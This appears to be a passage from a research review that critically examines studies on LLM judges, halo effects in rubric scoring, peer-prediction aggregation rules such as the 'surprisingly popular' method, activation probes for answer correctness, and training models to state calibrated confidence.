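High correlations between sub-scores don't prove a halo effect, because people who argue well often also write clearly. Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) therefore looks at what remains of each score after accounting for the essay's quality, the grader's severity and the difficulty of each criterion. For example, a grader might give a 7 on every criterion when these factors predict a 6. If a grader's deviations often move together like this, a general impression is probably driving the sub-scores.

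Sunkavalli tested 12 models on Portuguese and English essays. When models and people used the same scoring system, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of two human raters. An initial comparison had suggested that the models showed at least as much halo as trained people, but it used different scoring systems for the two groups. Requesting each sub-score in a separate call halved the effect, which makes the scores more distinct but not necessarily more accurate.

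An overall verdict can also differ from what the sub-scores predict. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had models compare pairs of responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. Scores on most of the criteria had rank correlations above 0.93 with one another. But a regression on all five scores, including their squares and products, left 26% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts unexplained, and up to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B.

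The verdict is therefore not a fixed combination of the sub-scores, but it may still add no information about which response is better. The part that the sub-scores don't explain could reflect a quality missing from the list, or it could be noise. Some of it may come from the program that read the judgements, which recorded a tie whenever it couldn't find a verdict. A regression could separate these possibilities by predicting human preferences from the sub-scores, then testing whether adding the verdict improves the prediction.

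Ratings can also be distinct without being useful. In *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), factor analysis supported five separate factors in ratings of AI-written feedback, so sub-scores don't always measure the same thing. But the clarity rating had a correlation of only 0.10 with the rest mainly because nearly all the feedback was fluent and the rating hardly varied. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found five stable factors in models' descriptions of their own behaviour, but four of them predicted neither how people saw that behaviour nor objective measures of it.

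### Predicting what others will say

A second-order judgement is a prediction of how others will answer, whereas effort, ability and style are ratings of the model's own work or someone else's. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people to answer a question and to predict how the votes would split. They then chose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that got more votes than people had predicted.

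One of their examples is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It isn't, but most people say yes. In a simplified model, 95% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 67% would say yes if it weren't. People know both percentages but not which case is real. Before consulting their own memory, they put the odds that Philadelphia is the capital at 7 to 5.

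Someone who votes yes is then 67% sure of being right, and expects this share of yes votes:

0.67 × 95% + 0.33 × 67% = 86%

Someone who votes no is 83% sure of being right and expects 71% of people to vote yes. Yes voters also predict a share above the true 67%, because both groups give some weight to the case where Philadelphia is the capital. "No" is therefore more popular than predicted.

Prelec and colleagues pair this with a question about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. They chose the numbers so that the votes and confidences are identical for both questions.

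| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No (right) | Yes (right) |

An observer with only the votes and confidences can't tell the two cases apart. The predictions show which case holds, so here they add information beyond the votes and confidences.

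The rule also worked with real people, who do not reason so neatly. Over 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, it made 21.3% fewer errors than the majority vote. Where Prelec and colleagues had also collected confidences, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. It made 48% fewer errors than the majority vote on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split, so they could rarely overturn the vote. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, later built such predictions into a statistical model that can also estimate each person's expertise from several questions.

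### Second-order judgements from language models

The surprisingly popular rule depends on a minority who know the answer and expect to be outvoted. Language models may rarely meet this condition because they share so many errors. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer yes/no questions 25 times each and predict what percentage of language models would say yes. Neither the rule nor the other methods they tried consistently beat a majority vote.

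On 100 factual questions, the rule's accuracy ranged from 1.1 percentage points below the majority vote's to 2.2 points above it, depending on the model. On 35 expert questions, the range was from 2.3 points below to 5.2 points above, but a single question changes accuracy by almost 3 points in a set that small. These samples are too small to exclude a modest gain or loss.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tried the opposite rule, which picks the answer that is less popular than predicted. They report in the main text that it was right on 80% of the expert questions, but in the appendix they say that the ordinary rule did well on them. Even if the 80% figure is correct, it is weak evidence that the predictions helped, because the individual models' majority votes were right only 9% to 29% of the time. Reversing those votes, without using any predictions, would have been right 71% to 91%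 of the time.

The models were much better at predicting the vote than at judging whether an answer was correct. But even a perfect prediction would add nothing once the votes were counted. A prediction helps only if the gap between it and the actual vote differs between right and wrong answers. A regression on the vote share and the average predicted share could use a gap in either direction, whereas the surprisingly popular rule always favors answers that get more votes than predicted. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that the direction changed between question sets, so weights learned on one set might not work on another.

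Predicted votes may improve calibration even when they don't improve accuracy. Liu's *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* had four models judge 871 code-review items and tested several rules that compare actual with predicted votes. All the rules were about one percentage point less accurate than the majority vote, but they lowered calibration error by 21% to 32%. Liu attributes both effects to the rules making extreme judgements more moderate. Calibration can improve this way without new information about which answers are right, as with the stretched confidence scales described earlier.

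*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) tested a variant of the surprisingly popular rule. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each gave psychology assignments a mark and a probability for every possible mark. The variant picked the mark with the highest average probability. It never compared predictions with actual marks, as the surprisingly popular rule does, so the study is only an indirect test of that rule. At all three universities, the variant agreed less well with human marks than a plain average did, scoring 0.48 against 0.62, 0.31 against 0.35, and 0.38 against 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement.

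In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove that the correct answer's average lead is at least as large under majority voting as under the surprisingly popular rule, which is a theoretical reason to prefer majority voting. They assume that models err independently once the correct answer is fixed, and they shuffle the answer options so that each is equally likely to be correct beforehand.

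A smaller lead doesn't necessarily mean more errors. With two options and equally accurate models, majority vote and the surprisingly popular rule always choose the same answer. If five models are each right 80% of the time and four of them vote yes, "yes" beats an even split by 1.5 votes. Under the surprisingly popular rule, it beats the predicted total by 0.96 votes, so it still wins. Shuffling also removes the shared expectation that misleads the majority about Philadelphia, so there is no such error for the predictions to correct.

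Ai and colleagues' own methods did better than majority voting on several datasets. The methods use answers to many questions to estimate how often each model agrees with the others, then weight the votes using these patterns, without asking models to predict anything. For a developer who already keeps such records, a model's prediction of the others' answers would be useful only if it added information beyond both the records and the answers.

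## How much does a model encode that its reports leave out, and can training bring it out?

A model computes its answers, ratings and critiques from its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network produces at each token. These may contain information about errors that never reaches the text. Researchers with access to the activations can look for it with a linear probe, which is a logistic regression that takes them as inputs. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula:

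p(answer is right) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one token and layer, w holds a weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ turns the weighted sum plus b into a probability. Researchers fit w and b to graded answers and test the probe on other answers. This separate test is essential because the probe has so many inputs (Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 activations per token and layer).

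To show that a model's reports leave something out, a probe needs more than a high AUROC. It has to predict correctness better than all the model's outward signals together. Those signals should be combined using a regression fitted to the same graded answers as the probe.

### Answering, checking and revising

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions without reasoning and rated its confidence in one of ten categories. In a new prompt, it was given each question with its answer and judged the answer correct ("Y") or not ("N"). It was then given this verdict too and answered a second time.

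Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. But the second answers often contained reasoning, which the first prompt had forbidden, so part of the gain may come from that reasoning rather than the check. The verdicts accepted 98% of right answers but also 68% of wrong ones, so their AUROC for correctness was 0.65, compared with 0.74 for stated confidence and 0.76 for token probability.

Stated confidence and token probability predicted correctness about equally well, but stated confidence better predicted Gemma's verdict. Token probability alone predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.668. Adding stated confidence raised this to 0.832 and provided about 0.08 bits more information per answer. Among wrong answers, token probability did no better than chance at predicting which ones Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.481), while stated confidence scored 0.737.

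Kumaran and colleagues then trained probes on the activations at the line break just after the answer in the checking prompt. Gemma processes text from left to right, so these activations can't depend on the request for a verdict, which comes later.

| What the researchers predicted | Answers | Outward signals together | Probe alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict | 7,223 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| The verdict on wrong answers | 1,764 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
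| Whether Gemma changes a wrong answer | 1,764 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether the changed answer is right | 856 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The outward signals in every row include token probability and stated confidence. The first row adds whether the answer was right, and the last two add how strongly Gemma preferred "Y" to "N".

The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of Gemma's verdict, so it mostly predicts what Gemma is about to write. This early prediction adds little for someone who can wait for the verdict.

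The last row matters more. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time, and the outward signals did not predict which new answers were right. The activations did, but only slightly. Adding the probe's score to the outward signals gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 9.5, or about 0.008 bits per answer out of roughly 0.9 bits of uncertainty.

### Correctable errors or easier questions?

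A probe could score 0.614 just by recognizing the easier questions. To control for this, Kumaran and colleagues sampled 20 more answers to each question and added the share of correct answers to the outward signals. Adding the probe still raised the AUROC for predicting whether the second answer was right from 0.915 to 0.934. But the likelihood-ratio statistic for this gain is 99.0, ten times the one for the 856 changed answers, so the test almost certainly included the many answers Gemma didn't change. It therefore doesn't show whether the probe does more than recognize easier questions among the changed answers.

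They also found that the verdict probe's weights were almost at right angles to those of a probe for this share, and concluded that the verdict signal is not a proxy for difficulty. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a similar result by Miao and Ungar for an accuracy probe and the direction in the activations behind stated confidence. But right angles are weak evidence, because two probes at right angles can still give the same scores. This happens when two activations always rise and fall together and each probe uses only one of them.

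Other tests have similar problems. When Gemma checked wrong answers written by GPT-4o, the probe predicted successful corrections with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86, compared with 0.64 to 0.71 for the outward signals. But Gemma had already answered most of these questions correctly on its own, so the probe mainly had to recognize questions that Gemma could answer. On MNLI, where the task is to classify how two sentences are related, the probe scored 0.862. This test included only pairs whose correct label was "neutral", so predicting success meant predicting whether Gemma would switch to that label.

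The signal for successful corrections also failed to transfer between datasets. A probe trained on TriviaQA scored 0.547 on MNLI, and one trained on MNLI scored 0.477 on TriviaQA. The evidence is stronger for Qwen 2.5 7B, where the probe scored 0.679 on changed TriviaQA answers, compared with 0.575 for the outward signals.

### First-order and second-order confidence

Kumaran and colleagues interpret their results using a distinction from neuroscience. In a first-order system, the signal that selects the answer also determines confidence in it. In a second-order system, confidence comes from a partly separate evaluation, which can indicate that the chosen answer is wrong. They compare the second-order system to a person who can't recall a name but still recognizes that a suggested name is wrong.

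Suppose a model gives "1859" a probability of 40% as the year the Suez Canal opened, "1869" 35% and "1854" 25%, and incorrectly answers "1859". The 40% already implies that the answer is probably wrong, so Kumaran and colleagues go too far when they argue that a first-order system has no basis for detecting this error. But a first-order system can't rank "1869" above "1859", whereas a second-order evaluation of the finished answer could.

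The best evidence for a second-order signal in Gemma is that the model's stated confidence predicted which of its own errors it would reject, while token probability did not. But this signal may add little information about whether an answer is correct. In the commit-or-abstain study discussed earlier, stated confidence improved on token probability mostly in predicting whether the model would stand by its answer.

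### What changing the activations shows

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether Gemma uses the activations at the line break, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer in the checking prompt with an average over many answers. This lowered d′, which measures how well the verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones, from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activations at the line break in one middle layer raised it to 0.89.

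These activations are therefore enough to support most of the check, but they aren't necessary, because erasing them alone had no effect. The last token of the answer carries much of the same information, and erasing both lowered d′ more than erasing that token alone (to 0.31 rather than 0.82 in one layer). The restored activations may also pass the answer itself to later layers, so the experiment can't prove that they contain a finished judgement.

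Restoring two later positions had no effect, although probes could predict the verdict from them too. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) also distinguishes reading a model's state from predicting its behaviour. There, probes could detect that a model was working from a corrupted intermediate result, but the model's stated confidence mostly reflected whether the final output looked plausible.

### Steering a model towards or away from abstaining

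*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confidence drives abstention. Gemma answered multiple-choice questions with four possible answers and an option to abstain. The researchers averaged its activations over 25 questions where it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, did the same for 25 where the preference was weak, and subtracted the second average from the first. They then added this difference to Gemma's activations, or subtracted it from them, while it answered 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without this intervention, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

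This shows that the direction affects abstention, but calling it "confidence" may overstate what it represents. The researchers chose the 50 questions partly by how little probability Gemma gave to abstaining, so the direction includes a plain tendency to answer. Their analysis attributes 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but it counts the drop in the abstain option's probability as part of that shift, and that drop is almost the same thing as the outcome being explained.

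The direction was also only weakly related to correctness. As the share of questions that Gemma answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. If the original answers stayed the same, about 51% of the additional ones were right.

The same study directly tested for hidden knowledge about correctness and found no evidence of it. A probe on the activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for token probability.

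### Trained probes and untrained reports

Other probes do much better than the model's reports. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two reasoning models on four sets of factual questions in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. They trained a probe on answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions, using the activations between the reasoning and the answer. The probe outperformed stated confidence in all 24 comparisons of ranking and calibration. For Qwen3-14B on EntityQuestions, which the probe had not been trained on, the probe's AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.812 for stated confidence.

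The gap between probe and report might reflect a difference in training rather than knowledge that the model withholds. The probe learned from thousands of graded answers which patterns accompany errors, while nobody trained the model's report in this way. Similarly, a doctor who never learns how cases turn out may give worse odds than a colleague who does, even when both see the same symptoms. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a regression to the outward signals, but this only partly addresses the problem, because a regression can turn a stated 95 into 70 but can't change which answers received a 95.

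Much of what the probe detects is also question difficulty. When Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was only 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for the other model, no better than counting how often each answer appeared among the samples. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) likewise found that early in the reasoning, activations added little to a baseline that included difficulty when comparing answers across questions, though they still helped separate two answers to the same question.

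The best reply to the objection is to train the report as well. Xi and colleagues had Qwen answer each training question 20 times, replaced its stated confidence with the probe's score, and trained the base version of the model on the edited text. On new sets of factual questions, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.542 to 0.113. Using the share of Qwen's answers that were right in place of the probe's score worked less well, even though that share estimates accuracy better. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's score is easier to learn because it depends only on what the activations contain.

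So a model can learn to state much of what a probe extracts. But better calibration doesn't necessarily mean the reports contain more information. The main comparisons are with rescaled confidence and other training labels, so they don't show whether another model trained on the same graded answers would do as well.

### Rewards for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did compare a trained report with separate predictors. They used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. The reward was:

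reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. At a confidence of 0.9, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability.

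The choice of penalty matters because a logarithmic one can favor deliberately wrong answers. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero would score 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B either on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, or on mathematics. For comparison, they trained a second copy for accuracy alone and fitted a probe and two classifiers to its graded answers. The classifiers were full language models that read the question and the solution. The table gives AUROCs, and each column reports the score of the better classifier.

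| Signal | HotpotQA | New tasks after HotpotQA | Mathematics | New tasks after mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report without confidence training | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Token probability | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Probe | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Classifier | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Trained report | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

On familiar tasks, the trained report has no consistent advantage. Token probability did better on HotpotQA, and the classifier did much better in mathematics. First training the model on 500 written analyses of uncertainty let the report match the classifier in mathematics, at 0.78, but lowered accuracy on new tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%.

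The trained report did best on new tasks, which is the strongest evidence here that training can bring out something an outside predictor misses. However, the report and the classifiers judged answers from differently trained models, and the classifiers were not true outsiders, because they started from the same base model as the answerer. The report also followed a written analysis of the answer's uncertainty, which took extra computation.

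The trained confidence added information beyond sample agreement. When Damani and colleagues weighted each sampled answer by its stated confidence, the vote was more accurate on average than a plain majority vote.

### Accuracy near the training data, consistency further away

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They defined accuracy as the probability that the model gave to the correct option. On topics left out of the training, the average correlation between the models' estimates and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 afterwards. However, the models stated their estimates in words before training, while the later estimates came from a probe trained together with the model, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect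 of training from that of the change in format.

The trained estimates often followed the consistency of a model's output more closely than its accuracy. Yax and colleagues scored consistency as 1 when the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 when it spreads the probability evenly. A model that gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of three others, including the correct one, has an accuracy of 0.01 but a consistency of 0.88. On medical topics it had not trained on, Qwen3.5-9B's estimates correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

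The same pattern appeared across datasets. Estimates from models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy in arithmetic but consistency in science and medicine. In general, the further a question was from the training data, the more the estimate tracked consistency.

This weakens the hope that a trained report will expose confident errors on new topics. An observer with the token probabilities can calculate consistency directly, so a report that only tracks consistency is redundant. On questions close to the training data, the report contains more than consistency, but Yax and colleagues compare that skill to an outsider learning from examples of the model's performance. The generalized correctness models described earlier learned this way, and did better than predictors trained on a single model's record.

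### Learning from critiques and verdicts

Zong, Liu and colleagues (*CritiCal*, 2025) trained models on explanations instead of numbers. A model answered 2,000 questions and stated its confidence in each answer. Using the reference solutions, GPT-4o wrote critiques explaining whether each confidence was too high or too low, and the model learned to produce these critiques.

For Qwen2.5-7B, this training raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.612 to 0.644 on StrategyQA, whose questions need several steps of reasoning, and from 0.628 to 0.630 on simple factual comparisons. Training on StrategyQA also raised the AUROC on mathematics problems from 0.571 to 0.593. Judging from the published accuracies, the StrategyQA and mathematics tests had about 230 questions each, so changes this small could be due to chance. Zong and colleagues did not compare the reports with an outside predictor.

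A higher AUROC does not always mean a more informative report. Training on mathematics raised the mathematics AUROC of a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 0.274 to 0.328. Both values are below 0.5, so the scale is again reversed. Flipping it would give 0.726 before training and 0.672 after. Training therefore made the report less misleading at face value, but also less informative.

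Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, rewarded models only for judging correctly whether their own mathematical solutions were right. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, improved from 45.6% to 62.3% accuracy in judging another model's solutions, whereas training it to solve problems left it at 46.0%. This suggests that it learned to check mathematics in general, not just facts about itself. For the 7B model, the two kinds of training gave almost the same result, 69.5% and 68.8%.

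Chen and colleagues also tested whether the trained model's verdicts add information beyond the agreement among its samples. Before training, combining the 1.5B model's verdicts with a majority vote changed accuracy by between −3.6 and +0.2 percentage points on four sets of problems. After training, combining them added 1.2 points on MATH-500, 1.4 on olympiad problems and nothing on a third set. It added 3.4 points on the fourth, but that set is a competition with only 30 problems, so the gain is about one problem. In the experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, the much larger outside checker improved on a majority vote by more, though the models and voting rules were different.
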